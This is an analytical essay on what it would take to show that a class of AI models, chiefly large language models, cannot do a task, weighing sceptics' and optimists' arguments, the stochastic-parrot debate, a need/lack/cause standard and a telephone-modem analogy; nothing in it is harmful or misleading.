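# What it takes to show that a class of AI models cannot do a task

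## What a claim of incapacity says

A claim of incapacity is a claim that a certain kind of AI model cannot do a certain task, even if it is made larger. Most such claims now concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Critics have claimed that LLMs cannot reason, understand what they write, or come up with a new idea. If such a limit is real, spending on larger models will not overcome it, and forecasts that extend the recent trend will be wrong about the tasks it affects. But most of these claims circulate as short sentences that don't specify which models they cover, what the task is, or how well it must be done.

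### How language models work

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. After each prediction, they adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. This stage, called pretraining, covers a large share of the text on the internet. Nearly all current LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

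A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next token. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass has the same number of successive steps for easy and hard questions. To produce a longer text, the software adds the new token to the input and runs the network again. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives them thousands of forward passes instead of a handful, and each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote.

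Post-training follows pretraining. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 report from the news site Transformer, describes how this stage has changed. At first, people mostly rewarded the answers they liked. Increasingly, developers give the model tasks with checkable answers, such as code or mathematical proofs, and a program rewards the correct ones. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The weights stay fixed after training ends. Users then use the model through a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

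Developers can scale the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute (the arithmetic) they use for training. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. Compute used while answering, for instance to produce a longer chain of thought, is a separate quantity, and arguments about "scaling" are often confused because one side counts it and the other does not.

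### The claim in full

A complete incapacity claim has five blanks. For every model in class C, trained with at most resources R and used under conditions E, performance on task family F stays below threshold T. In symbols:

*for all m in C with cost(m) ≤ R: performance(m, E, F) < T*

The class C includes all models, of any size, that share an architecture, a way of training and a way of use. E specifies the details of use, such as the number of attempts and the tools available. F has to be a family of problems, because a developer can train a model on the answer to any single problem. T is a number, stated together with the measured gap between the class's current performance and the performance the sceptic says it will never reach.

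R is the blank that people most often forget to fill in. The strict version of the claim puts no ceiling on R, so it covers even models that no civilisation could build. A version with a ceiling, say all the compute that anyone could buy by 2035, is weaker but usually enough for practical purposes. Some complaints about LLMs are claims with a very small R. The reporter for Transformer notes that she needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence in Florida, while Waymo's self-driving system (which is not an LLM) has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. That comparison is about how much experience a learner needs, not how well the learner eventually drives. A sceptic who relies on it also has to decide whether a teenager's sixteen years of looking at the world count towards R.

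To say that a class of models cannot do a task is to say that every model in the class fails that same task. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net, which more data and parameters make denser, but "there are always some small holes in it". Read literally, this means only that each model fails some task, which could be a different task for each model. The next model could succeed where the last one failed and fail somewhere else, in which case no task would be out of reach for the whole class.

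Cao thinks an LLM alone cannot produce truly new ideas because its weights are fixed. The difficulty is in judging whether a system has done this task, T. His company says that its own system, which combines an LLM with symbolic reasoning, designed a strong, flexible and light sheet modeled on a butterfly wing. The reporter and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar design, which looked passable to their untrained eyes. Scientists had already been publishing on such structures for decades, so it is hard to see how either result could show that a system produced a truly new idea.

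### Today's models, larger models, any model

Someone who says that LLMs can't do a thing may be reporting that today's models fail at it. C is then a list of existing systems, and anyone with access can check the claim. Or the person may mean that scaling alone will not help, so the models will still fail if R grows while design, training and use stay the same. The most ambitious reading is that nothing within the paradigm will help, which widens C to every way of training and using such networks, including untried ones. Evidence that today's models fail is easy to get, and people regularly use it to support the most ambitious claim.

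The sceptics in the Transformer report do not all make the same claim. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, said before he left the company that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", which is a claim about scaling alone. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, attributes to him the broader view that LLMs are a dead end. Someone who expects new training methods to do what scaling cannot could accept the first claim and reject the second. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also seems to be talking about scaling alone when he says that an age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that research, with big computers, must now take over. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, has raised over $1 billion for a company whose models are to learn from experience without imitating human data. He has also said that generative language,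 video and code will succeed without him, so he does not seem to be claiming that LLMs cannot do them. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

According to the report, the sceptics all believe that evolution gave human minds some basic ingredient of intelligence that training a transformer on text cannot recreate. They may be right, but nobody has yet specified which task a model without that ingredient would fail, and what score would count as failure. The report finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Investment in the alternatives shows only how confident the investors are, and companies that scale LLMs have attracted more investment.

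### One success, many failures

An incapacity claim covers every model in the class, including those nobody has built. One model that reaches T on F under E refutes the claim, but failures are much weaker evidence for it. If twenty models have failed, each larger than the last, that record is consistent both with the class never succeeding and with the twenty-first model succeeding, since all twenty are at the small end of the range. If the score has not moved while training compute grew a thousandfold, there is more reason to doubt that the class will succeed. But showing that it cannot succeed requires a theory that identifies something the task needs, that the class lacks at every scale, and whose absence causes the failures.

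A high score on problems that were in the training data does not refute a claim of incapacity. Neither does solving a single problem, if the claim's threshold concerns a whole family of problems.

Optimists benefit from the same asymmetry in reverse. No failure can refute the capability claim "some LLM will one day do this", because a bigger model might always come along. An optimist who answers every failure with "wait for the next one" can't be proved wrong, and neither can a sceptic who dismisses every success as "not real reasoning". To make the claim testable, the optimist also needs to give a date, a budget, or a curve showing when the score should cross T.

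### Where the class ends

Many disputes about what models can do are actually about which models the claim covers. François Chollet created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test whether a system can adapt to novel problems, and argued that LLMs would not scale to general intelligence. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that writes a long chain of thought, did well on the puzzles. In *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet explained that LLMs had plenty of stored functions but could not recombine them into a new program for a new task, and that "The o series of models fixes that." In a passage quoted on Willison's weblog, he describes o3 as searching through possible chains of thought, guided by the base LLM, and contrasts it with "single-generation LLMs". He has kept to this distinction since. In The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he separates larger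 pretraining runs from methods that let a model adapt while it works on a problem.

If Chollet's original class was pretrained models that answer in one go, o3 falls outside it and doesn't count against his claim, but if he meant what most people mean by "LLM", o3 counts heavily against it. Chollet conceded that his account of how o3 works was speculation, so it is a weak basis for deciding whether o3 belongs to the class. Both readings are coherent, but choosing between them after seeing the score is a problem.

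Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure deep learning, similarly distinguishes LLMs from LLMs with tools. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he discusses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is an LLM in a harness. He points to leaked source code with a 3,167-line component full of hand-written if-then rules, with 486 branch points, and concludes that Claude Code "is NOT a pure LLM". He calls it neurosymbolic, meaning a mixture of neural networks and explicit rules, and takes its success as vindication. He has a point about the class boundary, since the success of an LLM with a large rule-based program around it does not refute a claim about bare LLMs. But the leak cannot establish his further claim that Claude Code is better because of the rules and not because of scaling. Testing that would require running an older model in the same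 harness, and the same model in a bare one, and comparing the results.

If a class of models is defined by a shared architecture, way of training and way of use, then adding reinforcement learning creates a new class because it changes the training, and adding chain of thought, tools or outside memory does so because it changes the use. Under this definition, an agent's success can't refute a claim about bare pretrained models, but the claim is also less interesting, since hardly anyone uses such models. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) does better than most by limiting its argument to models of the "token-completion paradigm" and naming alternatives outside it, such as diffusion models and neurosymbolic systems. However, a model that calls a calculator is still completing tokens, and a reader could place it inside or outside that paradigm.

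A claim can also define its class of models by their training data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report, gives the arithmetic behind LeCun's claim that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, has taken in about the same amount of data. LeCun's claim does not cover models that also train on images or video.

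Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) provides a way to describe how wide a class of models is. He arranges the landmark discoveries as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with stacked layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. He then asks how new a paradigm would have to be if general intelligence needs one. LeCun's answer puts the last common ancestor of that paradigm and current models at deep learning. Marcus wants deep learning joined to something else. Chollet's line between o3 and its predecessors falls at 2024, a small branch by comparison.

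Alexander mainly disputes an inference often drawn from the incapacity claim, that general AI is far off because LLMs cannot get there. He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the remaining time is about as long as the time already passed. In one standard form, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years after *a* years have passed is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an advance of that size is nine years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to sixteen years ago, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25 per cent chance of one within about five. These figures match Alexander's own and do weaken the inference. But the formula also gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance the size of the transformer and more than 48 for one the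 size of deep learning, which he does not mention. The next large advance also might not supply what LLMs lack.

### Seven meanings of "stochastic parrot"

The best-known incapacity claim about language models began as the phrase "stochastic parrot." *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (David Manheim, 2026) finds at least seven different claims in later uses of the phrase and judges each one. Only some of these claims concern performance that a test could measure.

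| Version | What it claims about LLMs | Manheim's verdict | A performance to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They are Markov chains over tokens | Dead | No, a mechanism |
| Optimization-artifact | Their competence is brittle pattern-matching | Ill or dead | Yes, on unfamiliar inputs |
| Unreasoning | They have the wrong internal process for reasoning | Ill or dead | Only if behaviour can settle it |
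| Frozen | They cannot genuinely update beliefs | Dead | Yes, once "update" has a measure |
| Teleological | They have no genuine goals | Ill | Only if behaviour can settle it |
| Social normative | They have no accountability or social role | Caged and unkillable | No, a social status |
| Spiritual | They lack a non-computational ingredient | Unkillable | No |

People who agree on the slogan may thus disagree about nearly everything they mean by it. Manheim borrows Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for a group united by an ambiguous word. He observes that a critic who loses the argument over one version of the claim can switch to another without saying so.

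Manheim states some of his verdicts too confidently. He declares that LLMs are not Markovian, meaning that they are not processes whose next step depends only on the present state. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) describes language models as implicit Markov kernels, rules that assign probabilities to the next state given the current one. Both can be right. Manheim has in mind a table of how often one token follows another, and a transformer does not work that way. But if the "state" is the entire text in front of the model, a model that sees a limited stretch of text does fit the definition. With 50,000 possible tokens and 1,000 places, there are about 10^4,699 such states, far too many for a table, so the network has to compute its answer in some other way. Almost any computer with finite memory also fits the definition, so the label alone rules out very little. Manheim's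 word "dead" for the frozen version is also premature as a description of the debate, since Cao was still basing his case on fixed weights in July 2026.

### "Language models cannot reason", with the blanks filled

As it stands the sentence has a loose C, no R, no E and a verb where F and T should be. One way to complete it is this:

- **Class:** transformer language models that developers pretrain on text and post-train by any method, with weights fixed before the test.
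- **Resources:** any number of parameters and any amount of text, up to 1,000 times the training compute of the largest model on the day of the claim.
- **Conditions:** a chain of thought of up to 100,000 tokens, one attempt per puzzle, no tools or outside memory, and whichever prompt works best on practice puzzles.
- **Task family:** deduction puzzles that a program generates after training has ended. Each gives some forty invented rules about nonsense words ("every dax that is not red is a wug") and a statement that the rules prove, disprove or leave open, with thirty steps of inference between rules and answer.
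- **Threshold:** 95 per cent correct, where guessing yields 33.

The claim would be refuted if one model in the class solved 97 per cent of 1,000 fresh puzzles. The standard error at the 95 per cent threshold is about 0.7 percentage points, so such a score is unlikely to be luck. A model that passes the puzzles to a logic program would not refute the claim, because the conditions exclude tools. A best score of 60 per cent, 35 points below the threshold, would neither refute nor prove it. The claim may well be false already, since Manheim credits current models with expert-level reasoning in contest and research mathematics.

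Small changes to the conditions in a claim of incapacity produce a different claim. If the model can't use a chain of thought, the claim is about what it can do in very few forward passes, which is much easier to defend. If the model can use tools such as a logic program, the claim becomes so easy to refute that people would argue instead about whether the model or the program had done the reasoning.

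Some critics would reject the exercise because they define reasoning by its process. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* argues that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit the computations in a transformer. A perfect score on the puzzles would not refute this argument, but it doesn't predict that models will fail at any task either. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) also looks at process, but argues that the parrot metaphor no longer fits models with a chain of thought. These models reason differently from people, but they gain information from their own output, which parrots do not.

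*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tries to make the process testable. It defines a "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", on which token co-occurrence, surface syntax and similar symbolic patterns ultimately explain everything a model does. It then sets tasks that resemble small constructed languages, where a model that forms abstractions tied to meaning should shift its answers in a predictable direction. The paper argues that if models do this systematically, explanations based on surface patterns alone become harder to defend. Such a result would not refute the hypothesis, which does not specify how large a shift surface patterns could produce. To make the hypothesis refutable, a defender would have to set a numerical limit on that shift before the test.

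## What a theory has to show before the claim follows

Once a claim of incapacity has all its blanks filled, people can test it, but they do not yet have a reason to believe it. Since failures alone cannot establish it, a sceptic needs a theory of the whole class. The theory has to name some property or resource, X, and support three statements about it:

- **Need:** no system reaches the threshold on the task without X.
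- **Lack:** no model in the class has X, at any scale the claim allows.
- **Cause:** the lack of X produces the failures that people have observed.

Need and lack together entail the claim. Suppose that a model in the class, within the resource limit R, did reach the threshold T. By need it would have X, and by lack it would not, so no such model can exist. In symbols:

*need: for every system s, if performance(s, E, F) ≥ T, then s has X*

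*lack: for every m in C with cost(m) ≤ R, m does not have X*

*therefore: for every m in C with cost(m) ≤ R, performance(m, E, F) < T*

The deduction works even if only models in the class need X to do the task, so a sceptic can accept that brains manage without it. But there must be a way to detect X other than running the task. If X is "real understanding" and the only sign of it is success at the task, then the premise that the models need X is true by definition, and the premise that they lack X only repeats the claim that they cannot do the task.

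To show that a task requires a particular ability, a theory also has to rule out other ways of doing the task. Flying requires lift but not flapping wings, even though every flying bird has them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on searching through an enormous number of moves. Many people had been right that chess programs lacked human-style planning in abstract terms, such as control of the centre, but wrong to think that a machine needed it to beat the best human players.

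If a task requires X and a class of models lacks X, then those models cannot do the task, whether or not the lack of X has caused any observed failure. But outside mathematics, people can rarely prove either premise, so they have to rely on observed failures as evidence. A failure supports the claim only if the lack of X caused it. For example, no device with a fixed amount of memory can multiply numbers of unlimited length. This limit applies to both language models and pocket calculators, and it does not explain why a model gets the product of two four-digit numbers wrong.

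A theory can also correctly identify why models fail at a task without showing that they cannot do it. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-3 encodes "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". They think this explains much of why LLMs struggle with arithmetic on long numbers. Even if they are right, a developer can remove this cause of failure by splitting every number into single digits.

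### What philosophers ask of an explanation

The names need, lack and cause, and their combination into one standard, are this report's own, but the parts have precedents. The closest is in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023), which asks anyone who denies that LLMs are conscious to name a feature that LLMs lack and without which a system probably isn't conscious. This is a probabilistic version of lack and need. It has no equivalent of cause because there is no agreed test for consciousness, and so no record of failures to explain.

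Chalmers considers six candidates for X: biology, senses and a body, models of the world and of oneself, recurrent processing (feedback loops), a global workspace (a central place where the mind's parts share information), and unified agency. He concludes that every obstacle except perhaps biology looks temporary, because developers can build extended language models that have the missing feature. He thinks the premise that the models lack X may hold for the plain LLMs of 2023 but fails for a wider class that includes these extended models.

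The requirement to show a cause draws more on research about mechanisms. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a finishing one. For instance, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical state. If A → B → C represents a mechanism, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what one of those activities is. Yuan Cao's reported argument that LLMs cannot have truly new ideas because their weights are fixed is incomplete in this way, because it doesn't explain how fixed weights would make an attempt at a new idea fail.

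A theory of incapacity should describe what the model does instead, as well as what it lacks, because the lack alone doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. Suppose the theory is that a model has no procedure for carrying digits and instead guesses each digit of a sum from the digits close to it. A researcher can then check whether the model makes errors on 49,998 + 7, where the carry travels across four places, and few errors on 41,232 + 7, where there is no carry, as the theory predicts.

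In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver distinguishes accounts of how something could possibly work from accounts of how it actually works, with more or less plausible accounts in between. Ptolemy's circles predicted where the planets would appear, but nobody now thinks they explain why planets move. Craver also warns about filler terms, such as "encode" or "process", which can hide that nobody knows how something works. In debates about LLMs, critics often use "pattern matching" as a filler term, and defenders use "emergence" as one.

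Craver, following the philosopher James Woodward on this point, holds that an explanation lets people work out what would happen if conditions were different. If a theory says a model fails at a task because it lacks X, this suggests an experiment in which researchers give the model X, change nothing else, and see whether the failures go away. If they persist, the theory has probably described a possible cause and not the actual one. Even if they go away, the experiment doesn't show that every model in the class lacks X, because a larger one might acquire it without help.

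### A limit that held: the telephone modem

Engineering has a limit that meets all three conditions. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved a formula for the highest rate at which a channel can carry data with as few errors as one likes:

*C = B log₂(1 + S/N)*

Here C is the capacity in bits per second (elsewhere it is the class of models), B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the random noise. A voice telephone line has a bandwidth of about 3,100 Hz. If the signal is 35 decibels above the noise, S/N is 10^3.5, or about 3,162. The logarithm is about 11.63, so the capacity is about 36,000 bits per second.

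The class is every modem that anyone could build for that line, and the task is to send data reliably at more than 36,000 bits a second. Shannon's theorem shows that reliable transmission at a given rate needs a channel with at least that capacity, whatever code the modem uses. The line lacks the capacity, and a better modem doesn't change the line's bandwidth or noise. Modems fail at the higher rate because they have to choose among more signals that lie closer together, and the noise then makes the receiver mistake one for another.

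Modems reached 28,800 bits a second in 1994 and 33,600 in 1996, just under the limit. Soon afterwards, 56k modems received data over the same household wires at up to 56,000 bits a second. Shannon's theorem still held, because the engineers had changed the channel. By then most of the telephone network was digital, and much of the noise arose where the exchange digitized the caller's signal, rounding each sample to one of 256 levels. Internet providers connected their equipment directly to the digital network, so data sent to customers skipped that conversion. Uploads still went through it, and the first 56k standard left them at 33,600 bits a second.

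Engineers could also use the formula to see which changes were worth making. Doubling the signal power adds only about 3,100 bits a second, while doubling the bandwidth at the same signal-to-noise ratio doubles the capacity. To carry 56,000 bits a second, the old channel would have needed a signal-to-noise ratio about 87 times as high. DSL, the broadband service that replaced these modems, used the much wider range of frequencies above the voice band.

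Someone in 1995 could have used a correct theorem to predict, wrongly, that home telephone wires would never carry more than 36,000 bits a second. The theorem's limit applied to a channel with a certain bandwidth and noise level, not to the wires themselves. Shannon also proved that rates below a channel's capacity are achievable, so engineers with 9,600-bit modems knew that they had room to improve. Theories about what LLMs cannot do rarely include a matching proof that LLMs can do everything short of the limit.

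### What the common arguments leave out

A list of failures, such as the ones Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander have argued over, does not identify what caused them. GPT-3 could play passable chess but could not solve a small maze described in words, and it had trouble reversing long words. These failures may have one cause or several. GPT-3 may have struggled with long words because it received text as tokens rather than individual letters, while the maze might require a kind of search it had not learned. Such a list is mainly useful for developing a theory.

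"It only predicts the next word" describes the whole class of models without showing that the class lacks any capacity. Millière and Buckner use the term Redescription Fallacy for arguments that describe a system in plainer terms and conclude that it cannot have some mental capacity. The same reasoning would show that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers hitting strings. They add that the inference becomes valid if the critic has evidence that a system fitting the description inherently lacks the capacity in question.

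Chalmers separates what training rewards from what the trained model does. Natural selection rewards only reproductive success, yet it produced eyes and wings. A model that has to predict conversations about the New York subway would do better with some internal model of the subway. He cites research that trained a network on sequences of Othello moves and found evidence that it tracked the board's 64 squares and used this to choose its next move. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, also accepts that developers build and train LLMs for next-token prediction, but argues that this fact alone is not enough to answer simple questions about their output. A sceptic therefore needs more than the training objective to show that a model lacks an ability, though none of this shows that training for prediction produces every ability.

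*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) offers a version of the slogan with more theory behind it. It distinguishes training by teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token after seeing the correct text up to that point, from use, where the model has to continue from its own output. Critics usually conflate the two. The paper describes failures that it blames on next-token prediction itself and not on the transformer, and points to work that trains similar networks with other objectives. Researchers can therefore change the objective while keeping the architecture the same. If the diagnosis is right, the limit applies to a way of training, and developers can leave the class by changing the objective. The slogan also no longer describes how developers train most current models, since reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards whole answers.

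Arguments that AI models can't do a task because they differ from humans are usually right about what the models lack. An LLM has no body, learns from far more text than any child hears, and uses far more energy than a brain. The difficulty is showing that the task requires what they lack. Craver mentions that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply, though most people don't multiply that way. If the claim is about performance, a difference from humans matters only when the human way of doing the task is the only way. It matters more when the claim is about intelligence. Millière and Buckner describe Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses perfectly by looking up prepared answers. Most philosophers would say it isn't intelligent, even though it would pass a conversation test.

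One way to test any such argument is to apply it to people. For example, one argument is that a neural network cannot reason with variables as a program does because it is a finite circuit. A brain is also a finite network of cells, so the argument appears to show that people cannot reason with variables either. A sceptic can fairly answer that brains and LLMs acquire their wiring in different ways, but this changes X from a property of circuits to a property of training.

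### Arguments against scaling alone

Critics of the idea that scaling is enough have more detailed arguments than these slogans. Some only justify more uncertainty about what models can do. People have often misjudged which problems are hard for machines, and fluent language makes a program seem cleverer than it is, as ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, showed. Neither point identifies an X that the task requires and the models lack. People have also been confidently wrong about what a task requires, as they were with chess.

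Another argument is that methods often work up to a point and then stop. Adding rungs makes a ladder taller, for example, but nobody will reach the moon that way. The example is convincing because everyone knows that a long enough ladder collapses under its own weight. We can also explain why Deep Blue's search methods did not carry over to Go. A chess player has around 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a Go player has around 250. Looking six moves ahead means considering about 2 billion sequences in chess and 240 trillion in Go, and it is also much harder to write a rule that scores a Go position. A critic who compares LLMs to ladders still has to explain what would similarly limit LLMs.

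The language-of-thought argument goes further and includes both a claim about what thought requires and a claim that neural networks lack it. It began with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who was writing about human minds. People can think thoughts they have never had before, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one. Fodor concluded that thought requires symbols that combine by rules, so that the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of its parts. Proponents of the argument add that neural networks pass continuous numbers between units and have no such symbols, so they must hit a limit at some point.

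Both premises are open to doubt. As Millière and Buckner explain, Fodor's side argues that networks either cannot account for this kind of thinking or do so by implementing a system of symbols. The second possibility matters in a debate about how to explain the mind, but it undermines the claim that networks cannot do the task, because a network that implements the right system can do it. There may also be ways to combine meanings without Fodor's kind of symbols, in which case the premise that the task needs them would be false.

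SCAN tests whether a model can translate artificial commands, such as "jump twice", into actions when familiar parts are combined in ways that the training examples did not include. Early neural networks did much worse on these new combinations. Millière and Buckner report that many transformer-based models have since reached good or perfect scores, some with changes to the architecture and others with different training data. In one 2023 experiment, Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a stream of different artificial tasks, and it then generalised to new combinations with accuracy and errors similar to people's. At least one of the premises is therefore false for transformers on tasks of this kind, though we can't tell which from the scores. Small artificial languages are also very different from ordinary thought. A defender can instead make the weaker claim that networks could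 hold such representations but rarely learn them from a realistic amount of data. That claim is more plausible, but it is a different theory.

The critics give a small example that does include a mechanism. A fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, is trained to copy binary numbers using only odd ones. Since every odd number ends in 1, the network can get a perfect training score by always writing 1 in the last place, without learning to connect the last output to the last input. It then fails on even numbers. Adding more units or more odd numbers doesn't help, because the data still contains no number ending in 0 and nothing in the design makes the network treat all positions alike. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns in one place can carry over to another. The explanation may be correct for the simple network,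 but it doesn't show that LLMs lack the ability.

Some critics also point out that training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, so LLMs cannot easily keep learning after release. A plain LLM with fixed weights lacks this ability almost by definition. But it is unclear which tasks need lasting changes to the weights, since a model can also keep notes.

### What the optimists owe

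Optimists mostly have no theory either, so it would be unfair to ask all this of sceptics. The optimists' best-known argument appears in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. A model first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar. After that, better prediction depends on harder things, such as choosing between "he" and "she" after a name. Always choosing correctly improves on guessing by less than 0.02 bits per character. The essay argues that the last small gains therefore require the abilities people associate with intelligence, and that a model that predicted text as well as a person would need all of them.

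The optimist's need argument is that good enough prediction requires understanding, and scaling will lead to good enough prediction, so scaling will lead to understanding. Whether the first premise is true depends on how good the prediction has to be. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites a 2022 finding that language models were already better than people at predicting the next token of web text, yet those models were plainly not as capable as people at everything else. The comparison may be misleading, since the models stored far more facts and few people practise guessing words, but it leaves the optimist without a clear threshold for good enough prediction.

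The premise about scaling needs a resource limit, because a lookup table that stores every passage would also predict well eventually. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every sequence of twenty tokens would need about 10^94 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The optimist has to show that LLMs reach the required level at a price somebody can pay. *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists ways in which the argument could have failed, including a shortage of text and networks that stop improving. Its author, Gwern, also says he knows of nobody who predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do.

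Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that a model's prediction error on new data keeps falling in a regular way as training compute grows. If the error leveled off, that would refute it. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the error falls. They argue that no result could refute the strong hypothesis, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. The weak hypothesis is testable but of little interest on its own, since people care about abilities, not prediction error.

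Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right about the strong hypothesis as they state it, but its proponents can drop the claim that new abilities are unpredictable, and they recommend that optimists name the abilities in advance. *The Scaling Hypothesis* similarly asks critics which task and which number would change their minds. Refuting the weak hypothesis would not prove the sceptics right either, because even if the scaling curve went flat, a model could still gain abilities from other kinds of training.

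### When less than proof will do

Proof is too high a bar for most claims about the world. Nobody has proved conservation of energy from first principles, but engineers reject designs for perpetual motion machines without building them. The law has held in so many tests, on so many kinds of system, that an inventor has to explain why their machine would be an exception. A theory about LLMs could earn similar trust if it correctly predicted which tasks would stay hard for several generations of models.

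An uncertain theory can still support an incapacity claim. If a task is 80 per cent likely to need a feature, and the models are 70 per cent likely to lack that feature if the task needs it, the claim is at least 56 per cent likely to be true. Several doubtful theories can together give stronger support. Chalmers supposes, for illustration, a one-in-three chance that each of his six features is necessary for consciousness. If these chances were independent, a system that lacked all six would have only a 9 per cent chance of being conscious, though he warns that they aren't independent. A sceptic who uses this method to argue that models will never do a task also has to allow for the chance that larger models will acquire the features. If that chance is even for each feature, and everything is again treated as independent, the probability that at least one theory rules out success falls from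 91 per cent to 67 per cent.

A forecast does not need a mechanism. Suppose that the best score on a test rises from 40 per cent to 48, 52, 54 and 55 per cent over four successive tenfold increases in compute. Each gain is half the one before, and if that continues the score will never pass 56. It would be reasonable to bet against 70 per cent after the next tenfold increase, but not to conclude that no model in the class could reach 70, because we can't tell from the scores why the gains are shrinking. The cause might be the model, the training data or mistakes in the test. Optimistic forecasts that only extend a rising trend have the same limitation, because they don't explain the gains either.

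The burden therefore depends on the claim, and both sides can end up with a heavy one:

| Claim | What its defender owes |
|---|---|
| Today's models fail at the task | Test results under the stated conditions |
| No model will reach T before a stated date or budget | A trend, and a reason to expect it to last that long |
| No model in the class will ever reach T | Need and lack, with cause to connect them to the evidence where there is no proof |
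| Some model will reach T by a stated date or budget | A trend, and a reason to expect it to last that long |
| Scaling alone will bring every human ability | A theory of which abilities come with better prediction, and at what cost |
| The sceptic's theory does not establish a limit | A gap in need or lack |

Finding such a gap does not show that the models will succeed. Both premises of the language-of-thought argument could be false, and LLMs could still fail at the tasks it was meant to show they cannot do, for a reason nobody has thought of yet.

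## Whether a failure belongs to the model or to the test

To meet the cause condition, a sceptic has to trace the observed failures to something the models lack. But a model can also fail a test because the puzzle has no solution, the answer key is wrong, or the software cuts the answer off. A theory about transformers cannot explain these failures, because they come from the test.

The possible explanations run from shallow to deep, depending on how much of the system a researcher has to change to test them:

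| Possible explanation | Change that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Faulty task or scoring | Check that every problem has a solution, and read the answers that the scorer rejected |
| Prompt | Reword the request, add worked examples, ask for intermediate steps |
| Output limit | Raise the limit, or let the model answer in parts |
| Input format | Present the same problem in other symbols |
| Post-training | Test the model as it was before post-training, or train it briefly on a few correct answers |
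| Missing data | Add relevant examples to the training data, then test on fresh problems |
| Size | Train a larger model in the same way |
| Training objective | Train the same network towards a different goal |
| Architecture | Train a different network on the same data with the same objective |

Anyone with an account can check whether a failure comes from the task, the prompt, the output limit or the input format. Testing whether it comes from the training data, model size, objective or architecture usually means training a model. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, so researchers mostly run these tests on small networks. If more data or more parameters fix the failure, that is evidence against the claim that the class can't do the task, but if only a new objective or architecture fixes it, that supports the claim about the old class.

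Letter counting is the best-known failure attributed to input format. When asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", LLMs in 2024 often answered two. The likely cause, as with GPT-3's trouble reversing long words, is that the model receives tokens rather than letters. A researcher can test this by putting a space between the letters, so that each one gets its own token. If the answer is then right, the model can count and the encoding caused the error. If the model still miscounts long words, it also has some other problem.

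A failure can have two causes at once, one in the test and one in the model, which makes negative results hard to interpret. If a puzzle is impossible and the model would have failed a possible one too, correcting the puzzle won't change the score. A researcher who fixes the failure has found a cause, but can't rule out a suspected cause just because removing it made no difference.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

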